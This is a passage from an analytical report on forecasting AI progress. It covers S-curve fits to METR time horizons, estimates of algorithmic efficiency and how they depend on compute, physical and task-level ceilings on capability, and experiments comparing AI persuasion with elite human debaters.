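Here x is time and α is the gap between one midpoint and the next, which has to be at least 2. The theorem describes three phases. Before time zero, f grows almost exactly as e^(kx). Between the first midpoint and the last, it is roughly

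exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

and after the last midpoint it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

The relative growth rate of a single logistic curve S is 1 − S, which falls from near 1 at the start to 0.5 at the midpoint and then towards zero. When quantities multiply, their relative growth rates add, so the rate for f is the sum of 1 − S over all k components. With three components whose midpoints are 4 units apart, the rate is about 3 at the start, 2.5 at the first midpoint, 1.5 at the second, 0.5 at the third and 0.02 four units later.

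With a fixed list of components, growth therefore slows throughout. A forecaster who looked only at the early part would see near-exponential growth, but the doubling time would lengthen as each component saturated, until growth stopped. If a new component were instead added every α units of time, the growth rate would stay roughly constant and the trend could continue indefinitely. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model plateaus by construction unless another breakthrough comes.

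The theorem also fits recent history badly, because its growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's doubling times got shorter after 2024. The model fitted to the data can accelerate because of the 1 in the bracket. While reasoning is weak, the bracket stays close to 1 and contributes hardly any growth. As reasoning improves, the bracket starts to add growth. The theorem illustrates how gains from a fixed set of methods run out, but it does not describe the fitted model.

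### Dating the turning point

Ge and colleagues fitted several curves and reported each one's mean squared error against METR's horizon estimates. The size of the errors implies that the horizons are in minutes.

| Curve | Turning point | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 6 June 2025 | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 21 November 2024 (base), 6 June 2026 (reasoning) | 204 |
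| METR's exponential | none | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | not reported | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | none | 2,875 |

The table is weaker evidence for S-curves than it appears, because its curves were fitted to different objectives. The single S-curve is the only one fitted to minimise the error in the last column. METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the three two-part models were fitted to maximise the probability of the individual task results.

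The last row shows the problem. A two-part exponential model with almost no contribution from reasoning is the same as METR's single exponential. If both had been fitted to minimise the error in minutes, the more flexible two-part model would have done at least as well, but its error is more than eight times as large. The column therefore reflects the fitting methods as well as the shapes, so it cannot show which shape is right.

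Measuring the fit's errors in minutes gives more weight to recent models, which have longer horizons, so noise in the latest measurements can shift the turning point. Missing a horizon of 160 minutes by 10% gives a squared error of 256, while overestimating GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes by a factor of two gives only 16, even though the second error is far larger on a logarithmic scale.

The turning point for base ability is even less certain. From April 2025 onwards, every model in the data was a reasoning model, so the data don't include measurements of what their base models could do alone. The fit therefore divides later progress between base and reasoning ability by assuming that each follows a logistic curve. The analysis of GPT-4.5 also casts some doubt on the November 2024 date, because it found that a later and larger base model performed as well as the earlier trend predicted,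 though on different benchmarks.

Later models provide a better test. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, so newer horizons do not belong on a curve fitted to the old ones. Ratios between models' horizons are safer to use, because METR also re-estimated older models on the new tasks. GPT-5 came out two months after the single curve's turning point, so the curve predicts that horizons will never reach twice GPT-5's. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about four times GPT-5's, although the low end of the margin of error is still below that limit. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon exceeds the limit even at METR's lower bound.

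The two-part model has survived longer, mainly because its predictions nearly matched METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from earlier models could not distinguish the two. Since then, Epoch's index has kept rising, and results on METR's November tasks showed some capabilities still growing exponentially. Both count against an imminent plateau, but they do not directly test the fitted curve because neither is on the scale that Ge and colleagues used.

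### Alexander's rule for unexplained trends

Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He reproduced a chart that compared the next model released with their fitted curve, and he treated the result as a lesson in how easily people call a turning point too early. He compared it to two older cases in which the trend continued. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and annual forecasts of solar power have repeatedly shown installations no longer accelerating.

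These examples show that premature predictions of a plateau are common, but Alexander chose them because the predictions failed. Somebody who predicted in 1976 that the airspeed record would stop rising would have been right. A fair count would need a list of trends drawn up without knowing how they ended.

He argues more generally that the best way to predict a trend is to understand the process that produces it. When nobody understands it, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the scaling era from 2019, so the rule predicts another seven years on average, and he puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%.

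The number follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the trend's life. Let u be the fraction of its life that has passed, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the trend has lasted t years, its whole life is t / u. It continues for more than s further years only if u is less than t / (t + s), and the chance of that is

t / (t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, the chance is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of ending sooner.

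Setting s equal to t gives one half, so the median remaining life is seven years. This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, which makes very long lives likely enough that the average remaining life is infinite. Alexander uses both "median" and "average," but an average of seven years would require exponent 2, and the chance of ending within two years would then be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

The choice of starting date matters at least as much:

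| Assumption | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|
| Trend began in 2017 | 18% |
| Trend began in 2019 | 22% |
| Trend began in 2019, average remaining life of seven years | 40% |
| Trend last changed in April 2024 | about 50% |

Alexander gives 2017 as an alternative start for AI's dramatic improvement. The date in the last row is when Epoch's index began to rise faster. His wording supports using that date, because he says the forecast should depend on the time since the trend last changed shape. But a change of shape need not be a plateau, and the most recent one was an acceleration.

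The assumption of a random moment is also hard to defend for AI. People ask how long a trend will last when it has become conspicuous, and AI is conspicuous partly because its inputs are growing at rates that cannot continue for long. The rule was designed for people who lack such knowledge. The rule also gives poor guidance for aircraft. By 1976 the airspeed record had been rising for 70 years, so the rule would have given a median of 70 more years and a chance of less than 3% that the rise would end within two. One failure does not refute a rule about probabilities, but engineers who understood drag and heating had much better information.

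Alexander's strongest point is that anyone who says AI will stop short of some level should either supply a model of what drives progress or explain why the rule for unexplained trends does not apply. Ge and colleagues supply a model, but they derive its turning points from the shape of the curve and give no independent reason why reasoning methods would run out in 2026. Ord offers such a reason, which makes his argument more useful to forecasters, even if his numbers are uncertain.

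### Whether the next method arrives in time

A series of S-curves stays close to an exponential only if each new method starts contributing before the previous ones have faded, which is not guaranteed. Aircraft engineers developed several new kinds of engine, and then the speed record stopped rising. AI research has had two long periods of reduced funding and interest, roughly 1974–80 and 1987–2000, though computer chess players kept getting stronger through both.

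The timing may not be pure luck. Companies look harder for alternatives when their main method becomes expensive, and the alternative may already exist in a less developed form. Researchers were prompting language models to reason step by step in 2022, two years before OpenAI released a model trained extensively to do it. The field now has far more money and researchers, so a method that matters in 2028 might already have been published.

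Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several alternatives to scaling. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has founded a company to build world models, systems that learn to predict how actions change their surroundings. A robot using one of Meta's world models followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. Other start-ups are pursuing reinforcement learning in which a system learns from its own experience instead of human text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls the period since 2025 a return to the age of research. But the article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and much of what the alternatives promise remains theoretical.

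In the model of Ge and colleagues, the fitted turning points for base and reasoning ability are about 18 months apart, which gives a rough idea of how quickly new components must arrive. If the same spacing continued, the next component would reach its midpoint around the end of 2027 and would have to be improving rapidly well before then. The fitted dates are too uncertain to treat this as a deadline, and a slower arrival would at first lengthen doubling times rather than stop progress suddenly. Developers found one replacement, reasoning models, when they needed it, but that is only weak evidence that they will find the next one as quickly.

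## Whether better algorithms depend on more compute

Reasoning models came from better training methods. Such advances are a common reason for expecting AI to keep improving even if compute stops growing, since researchers could get more capability from the same number of calculations. But some of the best algorithms may only help developers who have a great deal of compute, in which case a limit on compute would also slow progress in algorithms.

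Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when a new method halves that compute. A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP and methods four times as efficient as those of a reference year has 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. In *GATE*, better software raises the value of every chip already in use, while better hardware affects only new chips.

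Multiplying compute by efficiency in this way is only valid if a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. A method that halves the compute needed for a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP would also have to halve it for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Algorithms would then be a source of progress independent of compute. *GATE* makes this assumption and lists it among its limitations.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

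The best-known measurement of algorithmic efficiency comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which parameters and training tokens become more useful over time:

effective parameters = N × e^(gt), effective tokens = D × e^(ht)

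Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the sum of g and h. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the total efficiency gain over the period at 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about ten-million-fold.

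The formula assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents on model size and data could change, so that the benefit of a better method could depend on scale. These fitted almost as well, so the historical record can't show which assumption is right. Newer models have also mostly been bigger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of greater scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could cut the estimate about tenfold.

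### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues used experiments instead. They trained a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the differences were small:

| Modern choice | Older choice | Compute saved by the modern choice |
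|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer's calculation | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | under 1.05-fold |

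The complete modern model needed 7.9 times less compute than a design from before 2017, but multiplying the separate savings from its components predicted 21.7 times less. A component tends to work best with the others that designers chose to go with it, so removing it alone hurts performance more than adding it originally helped.

The experiments left out several improvements that are hard to test in small models. Published estimates of these gains are about twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, threefold for better training data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Even if all the gains multiplied fully, the total would be about 76-fold, or 1/290 of the historical estimate.

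### Algorithms that improve with scale

Gundlach and colleagues propose that the gap exists because a few innovations save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. To test this, they compared long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and transformers at many sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer, the design that replaced it after 2017, lets each token draw directly on the earlier tokens in the passage.

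For each design, they fitted the formula

loss − 1.9 = K × C^(−a)

where C is training compute, 1.9 is the estimated loss of an ideal model, and K and a are constants for that design. The exponent a was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. This looks like a small difference, but it implies that halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. By contrast, a transformer without four of the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, so those refinements helped about equally at every scale tested.

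The second scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Hoffmann's 2022 rule instead increases model size and data equally. Following the older rule wastes little compute in modest training runs but more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this from Hoffmann's formula, not from experiments. They also had to assume that developers followed the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

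Extrapolating both effects to the compute of a leading model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a total saving of 3,360-fold relative to an LSTM:

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because savings multiply. Together, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total logarithmic gain. The historical estimate is still 6.5 times the total savings. Even if the missing part came entirely from improvements that work equally well at every scale, the two changes would account for about 72% of the logarithmic gain.

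If this is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from a few old inventions whose benefits grew with compute. Developers increased their compute about fourfold each year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increased with it. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against ordinary transformers, over which they are assumed to have a constant twofold saving. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend would predict continued algorithmic progress even if nobody invented anything new.

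### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Training it took around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so the 2023 figure relies on extrapolating compute by a factor of about 65,000. With the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. Better tuning could also change the result, since few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale.

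Two comparisons make the main finding more credible. At the compute levels of 2017, the transformer has a 77-fold advantage on the fitted curves, close to the 60-fold saving that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the same change using a different method. The advantage also more than triples between the two losses, which are within the range of the experiments. There is therefore good evidence that some algorithms work better at scale, but how much of the progress at the frontier they explain is much less certain.

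The estimate may understate the effect. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold saving in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that found the saving grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One estimated a sevenfold saving for runs of 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold saving for runs of 10²⁰. Some other methods become less useful as compute increases. According to one paper that Forethought cites, filtering out poor training text helps small runs but hurts sufficiently large ones.

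The experiments also cover only pretraining innovations through 2023. Reinforcement learning may depend on scale as well, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success. Forethought considers this likely but finds no conclusive evidence, partly because nobody has measured how much compute reinforcement learning saves at different scales.

### What happens if compute stops growing

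Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, contrast two simple models of how algorithms and compute combine. In the usual one, capability is their product:

C = A × T

C is an index of capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the other model, algorithms help only up to the compute available to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T

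Suppose that A and T both start at 1 and double every year, until compute stops growing after year 3.

| Year | Algorithms A | Compute T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 128 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 256 | 64 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 512 | 64 |

The two models' predictions are identical while compute is growing, so three years of steady progress would not show which was correct. Once compute stops growing, capability in the first model doubles once a year instead of twice. In the second, capability stops growing immediately, and even a sudden leap in algorithms, such as AI researchers might produce, would not help until developers had more compute. Capability in the second model would also recover quickly if compute started growing again. Doubling compute in year 7 would quadruple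 capability, because better algorithms would already be available.

Cunningham and colleagues present the second model as an extreme case. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reality lies between the two models, since algorithms did improve at fixed compute. Efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP rose roughly 20-fold over about a decade, compared with the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

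### Whether researchers would find different algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. A company that expects ten times more compute next year has little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount. When the scarcity of an input influences what people invent, economists call it directed technical change. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for algorithms that get better results from the same amount of compute, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

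Selection effects may strengthen this reply. Leading developers drop methods that stop helping as models grow, so few of the innovations they adopted will be ones that work best in small runs. Similarly, the data savings Kim and colleagues found came from methods that had attracted less interest while text was plentiful.

There is also some evidence of fast progress towards a modest, fixed target. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs did not contribute. This is hard to reconcile with the view that little besides that switch matters outside the largest runs. However, the figure measures time rather than operations, so part of the fall could come from making chips do the same calculations faster.

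One objection to this reply is that many of the innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested came from research at a scale only slightly larger than that of their own tests. The inventors were working with small models and would have welcomed a method that greatly improved them, but the gains at that scale were modest. An incentive to search also does not guarantee that there is anything to find.

More compute may help researchers discover better algorithms as well as use them. A saving of a few per cent in a small experiment is easy to overlook when the older method is well tuned, while a 100-fold saving is obvious even if the new algorithm is poorly implemented. Forethought infers that each increase in compute makes a new set of algorithms worth finding. If compute stopped growing, researchers could not reach the later sets, but they could still explore the current one, and few people have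 had access to runs of that size. Forethought therefore thinks progress at fixed compute might be faster in future than in the past, though the past record alone suggests it would be slower.

### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of up to sixfold a year. The review by Cunningham and colleagues includes two estimates for all stages of training together: 3.5-fold a year by Whitfill and colleagues in 2025 and tenfold a year by Epoch AI in February 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, giving most weight to the fall in the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond.

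| Estimate | Compute measured | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing compute | Pretraining | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP | Pretraining | about 1.3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All training | 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training | 10-fold |
| Tadepalli, science questions | Inference | 3.2-fold |
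| Tadepalli, pooled | Training and inference | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Estimates for all of training include post-training, which improved quickly after 2024. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the compute figures for models since then are uncertain. Tadepalli's estimate for science questions removes the effect of cheaper hardware but relies on the prices of a small set of openly released models over a short period.

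Most of these numbers measure how much compute a later developer needs to match a level of performance that somebody has already reached, so they are a poor guide to how quickly the frontier would advance without more compute. Catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one that already has the capability. But measurements at an old level of performance also miss the larger savings that scale-dependent algorithms bring at the frontier. For example, the transformer's advantage looks modest at a loss of 5.3.

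A more direct approach is to hold training compute fixed and measure how much capability rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that were at the frontier when released with later models that used similar amounts of compute. The median rise was about 0.4 units a year on the paper's own capability scale, but individual estimates ran from 0.1 to 1.6. This shows improvement without more compute per training run. It does not show what would happen if compute stopped growing across the industry, because the developers of the later models could learn from much larger runs elsewhere.

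### How much growth would survive

How much a halt in compute growth would slow the growth of effective compute depends on how much algorithmic progress stops with it. If developers have been increasing training compute fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute has been growing 12-fold a year, or 3.6 doublings. The rates for a halt come from the evidence above, except the second, which Forethought calculated from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025.

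| Algorithmic efficiency after compute stops | Doublings of effective compute per year | Share of the former pace |
|---|---|---|
| Still triples every year | 1.6 | 44% |
| Doubles every 13 months | 0.9 | 26% |
| Grows 1.3-fold a year | 0.4 | 11% |
| Stops improving results | 0 | 0% |

The middle rows are rough guides. They may be too high because they include the invention of the transformer, which researchers cannot repeat. They may also be too low because they leave out post-training and describe runs far smaller than today's largest. The last row would hold only if the extreme model were true.

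The dependence is also mostly one-way. If compute kept growing, developers would still benefit from scale even without better algorithms, and the transformer's advantage over the methods it replaced would keep increasing. If compute stopped growing, they would lose that benefit and might also struggle to recognise the next algorithm whose advantage increases with scale. A shortage of compute is therefore more serious than a shortage of text, because it would hold back two of the main sources of progress at once.

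Having several inputs therefore protects AI progress less than multiplying their separate contributions would suggest. If a shortage of chips, power or capital limited compute, better algorithms would probably keep progress from stopping completely, but they could not be expected to maintain the recent pace, and progress might slow to a small fraction of it.

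## Whether AI capability has a ceiling

Slow progress can still produce large gains if nothing stops it, so it matters how much further AI can improve. One claimed difference between AI and earlier technologies is that AI capability has no known physical ceiling. This could mean that physics sets no limit on computation, that a system can always do better at a given task, or only that no limit is close to today's level.

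Physics limits computation, and many tasks have a best possible performance. These limits would support a forecast that AI will plateau in the next few years only if they were close to what AI systems can already do, or at least to the ability of a competent professional.

### Physical limits on computation

Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = k T ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains why this rule, known as Landauer's bound, holds in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state, so the information in an erased bit must go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

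At room temperature the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per discarded bit. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), a modern chip uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one operation on 16-bit numbers, some 50 million times the bound for a single bit. The circuit discards many bits during the operation, so the real gap is smaller. If it discards 1,000, the gap is about 50,000-fold. Reading a bit from memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes roughly 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Much of the possible saving would therefore come from moving data less.

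*The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that the number of operations AI chips perform per joule rose about 2.9-fold in four years, an estimate that came from an AI model. At that rate, closing a 50,000-fold gap to the bound on energy efficiency would take about 40 years. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) predicted that processors would reach the bound in 15 to 60 years. Engineering problems appear much sooner. For example, the memory cells on one of the chip maker TSMC's 3-nanometre processes were no smaller than those of the previous generation.

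Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation with reversible operations, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. Real computers would still have to erase some bits to correct errors.

Lloyd derived a different limit from quantum mechanics. A computer with energy E can perform at most

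2E / (πħ)

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and in a volume of one litre it could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Nobody is likely to build such a machine. Its memory would be a plasma at over 500 million degrees, and disposing of its errors would take about as much power as the Sun gives off.

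Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit per atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. A current AI chip performs a few times 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, each made up of perhaps a thousand elementary logical steps. Lloyd's figure is more than 10²¹ times higher, a gap that would take about 140 years to close if chips keep doubling their speed every two years.

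These bounds do not limit capability directly, because they apply per joule or per kilogram and a developer can use more energy or mass. They also do not determine what a system can achieve with a given number of operations, which depends on its algorithms. Human-level intelligence is physically possible at low power, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

Drag, heat and cost stopped the growth of aircraft speed and processor clock speed long before either came near the ultimate limits of physics. The SR-71 set its record at about one 300,000th of the speed of light. Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter allows each bit to change about 10¹⁵ times per second, some 170,000 times the clock speed of the fastest desktop processors. Being far from these limits therefore does not distinguish AI from aircraft and processors.

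### The best possible performance at a task

Some tasks, including text prediction, board games and forecasting, have a best possible result that even unlimited computation cannot improve. This is a limit on the ability itself, unlike the top of a test's scale, which limits only the score.

No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss in Hoffmann's formula has a floor. Under the formula's original constants, Chinchilla's loss in 2022 was only 0.25 above that floor, which seems to leave little room for improvement.

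However, the loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them test a model's ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and that a better model gives the right answer a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The loss on that token falls by ln 90, or 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. The better model can now solve most of these hard problems, even though its average loss has closed less than 1/500 of the gap to the floor.

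Predicting a text can also take more ability than writing it. A scientist can report the result of an experiment in one sentence, but predicting that result would take an understanding that the scientist may have lacked. A model that reached the lowest possible error in predicting text could therefore be more capable than the people who wrote it.

Perfect play is the ceiling on skill in a board game, and how close people come to it depends on the game. Most adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. In chess, the best programs now beat every human player, and they kept improving long after a computer first beat the world champion in 1997. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) points out that even a superintelligent system could not play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games to search. This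 hardly matters in practice, since approximate methods play extremely well with far less computation.

Forecasting meets real uncertainty. A common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

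q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. For an event with a true probability of 80%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.17, and one who says 80% can expect 0.16. Without new information about the event, no forecaster can expect a score below 0.16.

Better information can change q, but in chaotic systems further gains soon require much more precise measurements. Weather forecasts are no better than chance beyond about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. If small errors in measuring the atmosphere grew tenfold every five days, each tenfold improvement in precision would extend useful forecasts by only five days.

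### A ceiling on general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that covers every task a computer could set:

intelligence of π = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, which includes a rule for giving rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so it can't exceed 1. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

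Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that by definition has the highest possible score on average. It begins with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives the simpler ones more weight. It updates these weights as it makes observations, and it always chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the long run.

Under this definition, general intelligence therefore has a ceiling, but no program can calculate exactly what AIXI would do. Programs can approximate it more closely with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge that the simplest methods need enormous increases in compute for small gains. They also mention the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours.

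AIXI makes fewer prediction errors on average than any other learner, but it is not all-knowing, because it still has to learn from observation. Genewein and colleagues list other limits that would apply to any superintelligence, including the time that experiments take and problems that no algorithm can solve. They add that we can rarely tell from these limits whether AI could do a particular task, such as curing ageing, because a good approximation is often enough.

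### Arguments for a ceiling near human level

We can't tell from any of these limits whether AI will stop near human ability. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it will in many of the tasks that matter. They accept that computers far outperform people at chess, where speed of calculation is decisive, but they think few real-world tasks are like this. People already use tools and work in teams, so biology limits them less than it would limit an unaided person. In many tasks, most of the remaining error may come from chance, which extra intelligence can't remove.

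"AI as Normal Technology" makes two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, argued in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and that its environment limits what it can achieve. A person who grows up without human contact never develops most human abilities, however good their brain. Most people with exceptionally high IQs do not make exceptional discoveries, which suggests to Chollet that circumstances limit them more than brainpower does. He thinks most human ability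 lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve only a little more.

Chollet's argument shows that intelligence depends on its environment, but not that AI capability is limited to near today's level. People can do far more now than they could 10,000 years ago, with much the same brains, because they improved their environment. AI systems could likewise improve their own tools and data, although some improvements would have to wait for slow physical experiments.

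Another possible barrier, described in *From AGI to ASI*, is that language models might be unable to form fundamentally new concepts because they learn from ones people have already formed. According to the report, a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. The recent mathematical results that the report credits to AI, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, are evidence that models can go beyond what people have worked out. They are weaker evidence that models can form new concepts, since a new proof may use only familiar ones.

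Even so, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least counting groups of AI systems. Developers can speed up a system, enlarge its working memory and copy it with everything it has learned. If no single system became more capable than a person, developers could still run millions of them together. The report offers arguments rather than measurements, and it doesn't establish how many problems such groups could solve better than their individual members. Persuasion and forecasting are useful examples because researchers have compared AI with skilled people at both.

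### Evidence on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy. A computer then randomly assigned them to a typed conversation in which an AI system or a person tried to persuade them, or to an AI chat about a neutral topic. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. Afterwards they rated the statement again.

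The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a later experiment, 43 of them returned and trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

The table gives each group's effect compared with the neutral chat, in percentage points.

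| Persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average, and the AI had about one and a half times the effect of elite debaters. These results are strong evidence that skilled people are not close to the limit of persuasion in typed political argument.

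The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and delays, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval of −1.7 to 1.6), even though its conversations were longer, averaging 6.4 exchanges compared with 4.7. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across all the groups, the change in opinion correlated closely with the number of claims and less closely with the number of accurate claims.

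This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Per word, the AI argued about as well as the best people, and its advantage resembles the speed advantage they accept that computers have in chess. But they expected a limit because they thought few real-world tasks reward speed as chess does, and persuasion by text turned out to reward it. An employer choosing between a canvasser and an AI system would have no reason to slow the AI down.

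The experiments also leave largely untested their exact prediction, which was about actions against people's own interests. Changing one's mind about policy is not such an action. The fourth experiment came closer, because participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, but that is a small sacrifice for a respected charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

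Hackenburg and colleagues also did not let people paste in text they had prepared, and no team worked together in a conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking of people with teams and simple tools, so the comparison may overstate the AI's lead over a well-equipped campaign. The lead might also be smaller in speech, or between people who already trust each other.

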